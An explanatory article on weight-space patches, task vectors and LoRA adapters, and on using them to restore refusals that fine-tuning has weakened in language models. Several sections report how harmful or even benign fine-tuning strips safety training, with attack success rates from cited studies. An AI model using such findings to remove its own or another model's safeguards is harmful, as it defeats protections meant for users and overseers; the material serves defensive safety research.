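# Weight-Space Patches for Changing Model Behaviour: Task Vectors, Adapters and Safety Repair

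## What a weight patch is and why safety needs repairing

A weight-space patch is a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the weights of a trained neural network to change its behaviour. Researchers have used patches to give models new skills and to remove unwanted behaviours. Much of the recent work uses them for repair, where the patch is meant to restore a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests after further training has weakened it.

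A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In a large language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are stored in rectangular tables called matrices, with several in each layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. To set their values, a training algorithm feeds the model text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly to raise that probability.

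Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a finished model, using a smaller and narrower dataset, such as customer-service dialogues or school mathematics. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the fine-tuned weights as $\theta + \Delta\theta$, where $\theta$ is the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that makes the dataset's answers more probable.

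After its first training run, a model only continues the text it receives. Before releasing it, its developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions followed well, and then on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The result is called an aligned, or safety-trained, model. In the work on patches, "aligned" usually means only that the model follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. The refusals depend on the same matrices as the model's grammar and arithmetic, and later training can change all of those matrices at once.

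### Deltas, task vectors and the update rule

Take two models of the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and subtract the first from the second, weight by weight. The result is a delta. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name "task vector" to one particular delta, the weights of a model fine-tuned on a task minus the weights of the model it started from:

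$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$$

To apply a task vector, or any other delta, multiply it by a coefficient $\lambda$ and add it to the backbone, which is the model that receives the patch:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

A negative coefficient subtracts the delta. Here is the whole procedure for an imaginary model with three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
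|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.70 | −1.20 | 0.50 |
| Delta | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Backbone + 0.5 × delta | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.65 |
| Backbone − 0.5 × delta | 0.40 | −1.20 | 0.95 |

With a coefficient of 1, the addition gives back the fine-tuned model. With 0.5, it lands halfway there. The subtraction in the last row goes equally far in the opposite direction, to a set of weights that no training run has reached, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model with those weights will work. Ilharco and colleagues found that it often does, and that subtraction can suppress what the model learned in fine-tuning. They picked $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data, which is still a common way to choose it.

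Someone can compute a delta from one pair of models and add it to a third model as the backbone, and safety repair usually depends on this. The addition is possible whenever the weight shapes match, but the behaviour may not transfer. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, name descent from the same pre-trained model as the most important condition for transfer.

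### LoRA: a delta made of two thin matrices

A full delta is as large as the model itself, which for GPT-3 means a file of 350 GB for every variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is far simpler than the matrices it changes. Their low-rank adaptation leaves the original matrix $W_0$ frozen and writes the change to it as a product:

$$\Delta W = B \times A$$

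Suppose $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, while $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so together they hold 131,072, or 0.78% as many as $W_0$. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$, but the changes it can make are restricted. $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers of the layer's input to 16, and $B$ maps those 16 to 4,096 outputs, so any information about the input that is lost in the reduction cannot affect the correction.

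For an input $x$ the layer now computes $W_0x + BAx$. Training begins with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Hu and colleagues also multiply the second term by a constant, $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank, so that they don't have to retune everything else when they change the rank. This constant is in effect a coefficient built into the adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian variant, still starts from the same formula and zero initialisation.

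Rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 shrank the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Storing a hundred customised versions then takes about 354 GB, including the shared base model, instead of 35 TB for full copies.

### Merging an adapter or keeping it separate

Since $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$ and is added to it, an engineer can merge the LoRA into the model by computing and storing $W = W_0 + BA$, then discarding $B$ and $A$. A merged LoRA is an ordinary delta (with any scaling constant multiplied in), and the model runs exactly as fast as it did before the LoRA was added. Anyone who kept $B$ and $A$ can undo the merge by subtracting their product.

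After merging an adapter into the model, the engineer can no longer choose between adapters at run time. A server that keeps its adapters separate can hold one backbone in memory and use a different adapter for each customer, or none. Hu and colleagues point out that after merging, requests that need different adapters no longer fit easily into one batch. Separate modules add delay, though how much depends on their design. An older type of adapter inserts small extra layers into the network, which engineers cannot merge because they are not a plain addition to an existing matrix. Hu and colleagues timed two versions of this older type on GPT-2 medium. The added delay was 21% and 30% for a single short request, but 2 to 3% for a batch of 32 longer ones.

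Separate adapters are common. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) collected records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found a valid adapter configuration file in 49,982.

The choice between merging a patch into the weights and keeping it as a separate adapter matters more for safety than for, say, translation. An operator can switch off a separate safety adapter or forget to load it, but a merged patch is copied along with the weights. A merged patch also acts on every request, most of which are harmless, so its effect on ordinary performance needs checking.

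### Prompts, filters and changes at run time

Most other ways to change what a model does leave its weights unchanged. A system prompt is text placed ahead of the user's request. It is easy to write, but it takes up room in the model's input every time, and other text in the same input can counteract it. An output filter is a second program that reads the finished answer and blocks it if necessary. The model remains just as likely to produce the blocked answers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filter. Researchers can also add to or overwrite activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input. This requires special code in the software that runs the model, and the effect ends when that code stops running.

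A merged patch needs no extra text, second program or special code. Applying one requires access to the weights, so if a model is available only through an online interface, only its owner can patch it.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Four measures recur in this work.

- Utility is performance on the harmless tasks the model is meant to do, for instance accuracy on mathematics problems.
- Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies.
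- Safety rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers safely. If a judge sorts every answer into safe or unsafe, it equals 100% minus the attack success rate.
- Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

The judge is usually another language model, but sometimes just a search for stock refusal phrases, and thresholds differ between studies. This makes figures hard to compare across studies, so it is more useful to compare the before and after figures within one study.

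Qi and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Then they fine-tuned two aligned models for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. This fine-tuning was not intended to weaken safety, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. A deliberate attack had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

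Newer models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 and on 5,000 Alpaca examples, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. It also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Results are in percentages.

| Model and method | Attack success: before | after 100 | after 5,000 | MMLU: before | after 100 | after 5,000 |
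|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

The jump from 6.2% to 75.4% after a hundred harmless examples is striking, but it came from harsh training runs. The same Llama model lost more than 13 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples it was close to guessing, which a developer would notice. The second row is arguably more worrying, because the model complies with nearly half of the harmful requests but still seems to work normally, with MMLU down by about three points. Qwen barely changed under the same LoRA training, so the size of the problem varies from model to model.

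The loss of safety from fine-tuning also depends on the training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the damage. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, gave an attack success rate of about 16%. Improving the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), batch size and related settings brought the rate below 5% with no loss of utility. One harmless dataset, ORCA, left the rate at or near zero even without better settings, so the damage is not inevitable.

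According to *DataRx* (2026), higher learning rates generally give better accuracy on the user's own task, so a user who tunes for accuracy alone will tend to choose the riskier rates. Even a modest learning rate does not always preserve safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA at a modest rate on two small models and two harmless datasets, repeating every run with five random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four passes over Dolly, the same Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

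As a control, they also replaced the human-written answers in the training data with the model's own answers to the same questions, and most of the harm disappeared. This suggests that the harm came mainly from the unfamiliar content or style of the new data, not from training itself. The effect is not limited to general instructions or to text. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after LoRA training on school mathematics, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 87% in audio models after training on selected harmless recordings.

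### Why repair comes afterwards

The obvious remedy is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding between 250 and 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate of fully harmful answers from 31.8% to roughly 20%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. The remedy also depends on the cooperation of everyone who fine-tunes the model, which for open models is a great many people. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small base models on Hugging Face.

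Companies that fine-tune models for customers have more control, but they don't know in advance what data and settings a customer will bring. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) group the provider's options by timing. The provider can make the model more resistant to harmful training before the customer's training starts, constrain the training itself, or repair the model afterwards. They argue that enough harmful data can defeat the first two. A repair is applied after the damage is done, and the provider can prepare it once and use it on many customers' models.

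A small repair can probably work. Guo and colleagues took models whose safety had been broken by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and trained them on 10 safety examples, which reduced the attack success rate to 0%. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They also recovered some refusals without changing the weights, by starting the model's answer with an apology. In one Llama model that had received extra safety training before the harmless data, this cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. Apparently the model still detects that a request is harmful, but fine-tuning has disrupted the step from detection to refusal. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the weights rather than removing it.

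However, a model that refused every request would also have a rate of 0%. The utility tests in that recovery experiment were MMLU and two similar multiple-choice exams. These mostly measure which option the model assigns the highest probability, so they could easily miss a new tendency to refuse harmless requests.

The patches that providers actually merge face a related difficulty. In the usual construction, as Li and colleagues describe it, the provider deliberately trains an unsafe copy of the aligned model, subtracts the copy from the original, and adds the difference to the customer's model with a coefficient $\lambda$:

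$$\theta_{\text{deployed}} = \theta_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

If $\lambda$ is too small, the harmful behaviour stays. As $\lambda$ grows, the patch increasingly damages the model's performance on the task the customer fine-tuned it for. A value that suits one customer's model may also be wrong for another's.

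## Why adding and subtracting weight differences works, and on which models

Adding two deltas to a backbone does not always add up their effects. A network's layers run one after another, so a change in an early layer passes through every change in the later ones. Suppose a toy network has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at 1, and its output for an input $x$ is $w_2 w_1 x$. One delta adds 0.1 to $w_1$ and another adds 0.1 to $w_2$. Each alone raises the output from $x$ to $1.1x$. Together they raise it to $1.21x$, slightly more than the $1.20x$ expected from summing their effects. If each delta adds 1 instead of 0.1, the output is $4x$, while summing the effects would give $3x$.

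The effects of deltas therefore nearly add up only when the deltas are small. Real networks have many layers with nonlinear functions between them, so the leftover terms aren't guaranteed to stay small. In practice they often do, provided the models are related in the right way.

### The shared starting point

In every experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, the models that contributed task vectors had started from the same pre-trained weights. This matters because swapping two hidden units within a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starts may therefore do the same job with their units in different orders, and a delta taken from one would change the wrong units in the other. Fine-tuning from a common checkpoint keeps the units in the same order.

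Adding task vectors from models with the same starting weights does not work well if those weights are random. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, trained separate vision networks on eight image-classification tasks from the same random weights. The separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding up their task vectors gave a model with 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. With CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, the same kind of addition reached 71.4%. They conclude that models acquire the property that makes weight arithmetic work during pre-training. Part of the failure may also come from how far the weights moved, since a network that starts from random weights probably has to change them much more to learn anything.

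Pre-training also seems to leave related models connected by low-loss paths. Loss is the error that training reduces. Earlier studies, which Ilharco and colleagues review, found that one can often move in a straight line from one network's weights to another's without losing accuracy along the way, as long as the two share part of their training history. This bears directly on addition. The midpoint between two fine-tuned models is

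$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \tau_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \tau_2) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the shared pre-trained weights. Adding two task vectors with coefficients of 0.5 therefore lands on the path. High learning rates spoil this. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at higher rates, the summed model lost accuracy faster than the individual models did, so a rate that looks acceptable for one model can still produce a poor task vector. Low-loss paths can't explain subtraction, however, because a negative coefficient leads away from the fine-tuned model and off the path.

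### Near-right angles

Ilharco and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between CLIP task vectors. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Most pairs were close to 0. The largest exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as two datasets of satellite images, or handwritten digits and house numbers. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that task vectors can be combined with little interference because they are nearly at right angles.

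Language models show the same pattern. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, compared the deltas of several models built on Llama. The delta that turns Llama 3.1 8B into Meta's instruction-following model was almost at right angles to the delta that turns the same base into DeepSeek's reasoning model. The deltas for Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 instruction models were noticeably similar, which Cao and colleagues attribute to shared training data.

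Right angles between deltas are weaker evidence than they may seem. In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so we would expect even unrelated deltas to have a cosine near 0. Perpendicular deltas can also still interfere. The toy network's two deltas change different weights, so they are at exactly 90 degrees, but their effects still multiply. The angle only indirectly measures how the deltas change the model's outputs, which is what matters.

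### Testing the linear explanation

The simplest account of weight arithmetic is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the leftover terms hardly count. Close to the starting weights, a smooth network behaves almost like its first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(x;\theta_0 + \tau) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. Multiplying each entry of the delta by the matching gradient entry and summing the products gives the predicted change in the output. Under this approximation, adding two deltas changes the output by exactly the sum of their separate effects, whatever their size.

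If fine-tuning stayed in this linear regime, replacing the network with its linear approximation would make no difference. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by taking task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP on the eight tasks and applying them to both the real network and its linear approximation. For addition, they scaled the sum of all eight vectors by one coefficient. For negation, they subtracted one vector at a time and looked for the largest drop in accuracy on that task that still kept 95% of the accuracy on ImageNet, a general image dataset used as the control. The results below are average accuracies in percent for a smaller and a larger CLIP model. "Share kept" is the accuracy after addition relative to that of separately fine-tuned models.

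| Model | Addition: accuracy | Addition: share kept | Negation: accuracy left on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, pre-trained only | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| Smaller, real network | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Smaller, linear approximation | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Larger, pre-trained only | 64.4 | – | 64.4 |
| Larger, real network | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| Larger, linear approximation | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 |

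The linear approximation scores 14 points lower than the full network on addition in the smaller model and 10 points lower in the larger. So the parts of the network that the approximation leaves out contribute to the result, and the linear explanation is incomplete. But negation removed more of the target task's performance from the approximation, and after addition the approximation kept a larger share of its single-task performance. It starts out worse at each task but loses less to interference between tasks.

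### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that weight arithmetic needs something other than linearity, which they call weight disentanglement. Let $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_T$ be task vectors with coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T$, and let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$. These sets must not overlap. The network is weight disentangled if

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t) + g_0(x)$$

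where $g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t) = 0$ for every $x$ outside $\mathcal{D}_t$, and $g_0(x) = 0$ for every $x$ inside any of the task sets.

The left side is the output of the model with all the task vectors added. On the right, $g_t$ is the part of the output that depends on task vector $t$ alone, and it is zero except on that task's own inputs. The term $g_0$ covers everything else and contains no task vector. So if a model has one vector for traffic signs and one for satellite images, its output for a photo of a stop sign is the same as it would be without the satellite vector, and its output for a photo of a dog is the same as the pre-trained model's. The functions $g_t$ can be nonlinear.

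As an explanation this is rather thin. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues themselves note that the condition is equivalent to saying that task arithmetic works, so it describes success without saying where success comes from. Its main value is that it can be measured. For two tasks, they define the disentanglement error as

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}\big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t),\; f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

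The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}$ means an average over the inputs of task $t$. For a classifier, "dist" is 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 if they agree. So the error is the share of answers on task 1 that change when someone adds the second vector, plus the share on task 2 that change when someone adds the first. The error doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a disentangled model can still be inaccurate.

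On CLIP, the error was small when the two coefficients were near zero and grew once both exceeded 1. This fits with the best coefficients usually being below 1 in practice. The linear approximation had low error over a wider range, which explains why it kept more of its accuracy and could forget a task with less effect on others.

### Training deltas to interfere less

Linearised networks interfere less but perform worse, and one remedy is to fine-tune the linearised network itself, which researchers call tangent-space fine-tuning. Training then optimises the delta under the linear formula instead of reusing one from the nonlinear network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that this raised the smaller CLIP model's accuracy on addition to 76.5%, against 71.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered its accuracy on the target task after negation to 10.9%, against 24.0%. For the larger model,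 the gain on addition was only 3.4 points.

The method has a practical drawback for patches. Its results apply to the linearised network, which is a different function from the ordinary model and takes more compute to run. Adding such a delta to an ordinary model may not give the same figures.

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, point out that linearity is not sufficient either. In a linear model the effects of two deltas add up, but the delta for traffic signs may still change the output for satellite images. To prevent this, they need

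$$\tau_t^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that belongs to another task}$$

Checking that directly would require data from all the other tasks, which the person training one delta rarely has. Their method, TaLoS, avoids the need for this data by changing only weights that hardly affect the output. It first scores every weight by how much a small change in it would alter the model's predicted probabilities, averaged over some sample data. It then fine-tunes only the lowest-scoring 1 to 10% and freezes the rest. This relies on the same weights being unimportant for every task. To test that, Iurada and colleagues removed the 10% of weights that scored lowest on one dataset and found that the model also largely kept its accuracy on the other datasets.

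They compared TaLoS with ordinary and tangent-space fine-tuning on the smaller CLIP model and on T5-Large, a language model. Accuracies are in percent, and "time" is seconds per training step.

| Method | CLIP: addition | CLIP: left after negation | CLIP: time | T5: addition | T5: left after negation | T5: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 47.7 | 47.7 | – | 51.7 | 51.7 | – |
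| Ordinary | 71.3 | 24.0 | 0.37 | 75.4 | 41.5 | 0.99 |
| Tangent-space | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.70 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 1.89 |
| TaLoS | 79.7 | 11.0 | 0.16 | 79.1 | 37.2 | 0.49 |

TaLoS produces an ordinary delta for an ordinary network, and it trains faster than either alternative. The language results are weaker than the image results. Tangent-space fine-tuning made addition worse on T5-Large, and no method lowered performance on the target task much without also lowering it on the control task. On the larger CLIP model, TaLoS beat tangent-space fine-tuning on addition by less than a tenth of a point.

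Safety repair also differs from the addition tests, where every vector in the sum came from the same method. A provider can train its safety patch with that method, but the customer's delta usually comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which may have changed any weight in the model. TaLoS could limit the damage that the patch does to the customer's task, but it can't undo changes that the customer's training has already made to the weights behind refusals.

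### How the relation between two tasks decides the outcome

None of this work predicts when addition or subtraction will fail. *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which they work in a very simple case. The model is a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a sequence of tokens. Some tokens carry a pattern $\mu$, others carry its opposite $-\mu$, and the rest are irrelevant. The right answer depends on which pattern is more frequent.

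Two tasks have patterns $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, both of length 1. The inner product $\alpha = \mu_1^\top\mu_2$, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the tasks are related. They are aligned if $\alpha$ is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero and contradictory if it is negative. The edited model is $\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2$, which includes the full first task vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the second to add or subtract. Given enough training data, training steps and hidden units, Li and colleagues prove the following.

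- Addition gives a model that is good at both tasks if $\alpha \geq 0$ and $\lambda \geq 1 - \alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a small constant. The more the tasks have in common, the less of the second vector is necessary. For contradictory tasks, they find no $\lambda$ that works.
- The model is bad at the second task and still good at the first if the tasks are irrelevant and $\lambda \leq 0$, or if they are contradictory and $\lambda$ is negative within certain limits. For aligned tasks this is possible only when $\alpha$ is well below 1, and then only by adding little or none of the second vector.

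In both cases the bound on the first task's error contains the term $|\lambda|\beta$, so a large coefficient of either sign can increase that error. The same conditions hold if a rank-1 matrix replaces each task vector, which gives some support for using LoRA to make task vectors. But each task in this simple setting has only one pattern, and real tasks would need a higher rank.

The guarantee for forgetting is weaker than it sounds. With irrelevant tasks, $\lambda = 0$ already satisfies the condition, because a model without the second vector never learned the second task. Removing a behaviour already in the backbone is harder.

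Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a larger vision transformer that classified coloured digits as odd or even. In the first dataset, colour was a strong clue to the answer. In the second, it was no clue, the same clue or the opposite clue. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first and second datasets at the best $\lambda$ for each aim.

| Relation | Keep both tasks | Forget the second |
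|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8 and 88.4 ($\lambda = 1.4$) | 95.0 and 50.3 ($\lambda = -0.6$) |
| Aligned | 95.6 and 92.5 ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 95.2 and 90.5 ($\lambda = 0$) |
| Contradictory | 79.5 and 62.5 ($\lambda = 0.6$) | 94.2 and 5.0 ($\lambda = -1$) |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the result for irrelevant tasks is real forgetting. With 5.0% on contradictory tasks, the model has instead learned to reverse its answers, since it could not be wrong 95% of the time on a two-way question without still distinguishing the two options.

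They also tested forgetting on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They first trained it on two *Harry Potter* novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, so that it had something to forget, and then subtracted a task vector made from the first *Harry Potter* novel. Its score for reproducing that novel's text fell by 37%. The score for the second *Harry Potter* novel, a similar task that was not the target, fell almost as much, by 35%, and the score for *Pride and Prejudice* fell by 15%. Subtracting a LoRA vector of rank 32 lowered the first novel's score by 36% but affected the other two somewhat less, lowering their scores by 24% and 14%.

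### Harmful and harmless requests

These experiments covered image labels, language benchmarks and novels, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference. Trouble is likely where tasks have overlapping inputs, because the definition of disentanglement requires inputs that don't overlap. Traffic signs and satellite photos look so different that a network can easily process them separately. But a request for help killing a frozen computer program has much the same wording as a request for help killing a neighbour, and a safety patch has to change the answer to the second without changing the answer to the first.

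The sets of harmful and harmless requests are still strictly separate if every request is one or the other. But the network needs an internal signal that distinguishes them, and the patch must act only when that signal is present. Where the signal is weak, a patch strong enough to stop harmful requests will probably block harmless ones too, so over-refusal can be seen as a form of interference.

Some requests can't be sorted by their text. The same question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone planning to use it, so the two sets overlap and the definition no longer applies. A customer's fine-tuning can create the same problem. If a hospital trains a model to answer such questions and the safety patch trains it to refuse them, the two deltas push the model toward opposite outputs for the same input. This resembles the contradictory case in the theorem,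 where no coefficient gave both results, though a single-layer classifier is very different from a chat model.

Subtraction carries a different risk, because the usual safety vector is made by subtracting an unsafe copy of the model. Complying with a harmful request and following a harmless instruction are similar skills, so removing the model's ability to do the first could also weaken its ability to follow harmless instructions.

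The disentanglement error also suggests two tests for such damage. The first compares the customer's model with and without the patch on harmless requests and counts how often the answer changes in substance. The second compares the patched customer model with the patched original on harmful requests. The choice of harmless requests matters a great deal. School mathematics is far from anything a safety patch should affect, so an unchanged mathematics score is weak evidence that the patch leaves helpfulness intact.

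### Moving a delta to another checkpoint

So far, every task vector has been applied to the model it started from, or a closely related one. Providers would also like to reuse a task vector on models that have since had a lot more training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this across languages in *Chat Vector*. They subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained, mostly in English, to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They then added the difference to Llama 2 models that had been further pre-trained on Chinese text. They hoped Meta's safety training would carry over without any Chinese safety data.

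It largely did. In one series of experiments, they trained their own Traditional Chinese model on 3.1 billion tokens of text. They also tried the chat vector on Chinese-LLaMA, an existing model. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged unsafe, for 200 Chinese prompts in each of three categories, and the percentage of all answers to safety prompts that were in Chinese.

| Model | Insults | Crime | Privacy | In Chinese |
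|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, fine-tuned on instructions | 66.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 | 99.9 |
| The same + chat vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Own model without fine-tuning + chat vector | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese training and fine-tuning | 13.0 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 99.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning + chat vector | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20.9 |
| The same + half the chat vector | 47.5 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 99.9 |
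| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned + chat vector | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 48.1 |
| The same + half the chat vector | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |

The second and fourth rows give the most useful comparison for safety repair. Training the safe chat model on Chinese left 14.5% of answers about crime unsafe, compared with 2.5% when the training came first and the safety vector was added afterwards. GPT-4 also rated the patched model as more helpful on 80 general questions, giving it an average of 7.37 out of 10, against 6.46 for the model that started from Llama 2 Chat and 6.13 for the fine-tuned model without the vector.

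Applying the full vector to Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning made the model answer four out of five safety prompts in a language other than Chinese, usually English, so its low unsafe rates are weak evidence of safety in Chinese. Halving the coefficient made the model answer in Chinese again, but raised the rate of unsafe answers about insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. Half the vector worked very well on the fine-tuned version of the same model. Huang and colleagues had no method for finding the right coefficient.

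They also report that the vector did not erase knowledge, because scores on a Chinese multiple-choice exam stayed about the same (25.9% before, 26.9% after). But each question has four options, so both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the exam couldn't have detected much loss.

When the target model has a different vocabulary, part of the delta doesn't fit. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B. They left out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, and added the rest of Mistral's chat vector at half strength. The resulting model scored 7.77 for helpfulness, against 7.34 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version.

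Cao and colleagues, who work at Meta, moved a delta to a newer release instead. They took everything that post-training (the instruction and preference training after pre-training) had changed in Llama 3 and added it to the base model of Llama 3.1:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base, 3.1}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct, 3}} - \theta_{\text{base, 3}})$$

The 70-billion-weight version reached about 95% of the average score of Meta's official Llama 3.1 instruction model, without any training. The 8-billion-weight version reached about 90%, by the same calculation from the reported figures. Its largest gaps were in competition mathematics (28.9% against the official model's 49.7%) and in one test of using software tools (51.9% against 82.1%).

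Over the twelve benchmarks in the table for the 70-billion-parameter models, the new base with the old delta averages 75.9, which is 95% of the official new model's 80.1 but slightly below the old Llama 3 instruction model's 76.2. The delta kept nearly all its value in the move, but the newer base added nothing on these tests. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to carry a patch forward, but less so for anyone hoping to skip post-training.

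The coefficient mattered less here than for the chat vector. Cao and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 1.5 and found mostly flat curves with the peak near 1. They also found that they could predict the resulting score by adding the old base's gain from post-training to the new base's score. This prediction accounted for over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements. Some of that close fit must come from differences in benchmark difficulty, since any sensible prediction would be higher for a test on which models score 90% than for one on which they score 30%.

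Adding a post-training delta after further pre-training weakened existing skills more in a small model than in a large one. Cao and colleagues trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models on a document that was new to them, then added Llama 3.1's post-training delta. Both models then answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the official models answered none. But the 8-billion model fell from 69.5% to 60.4% on a programming test and from 67.9% to 56.5% on a function-calling test. The 70-billion model lost 1.2 and 4.4 points respectively.

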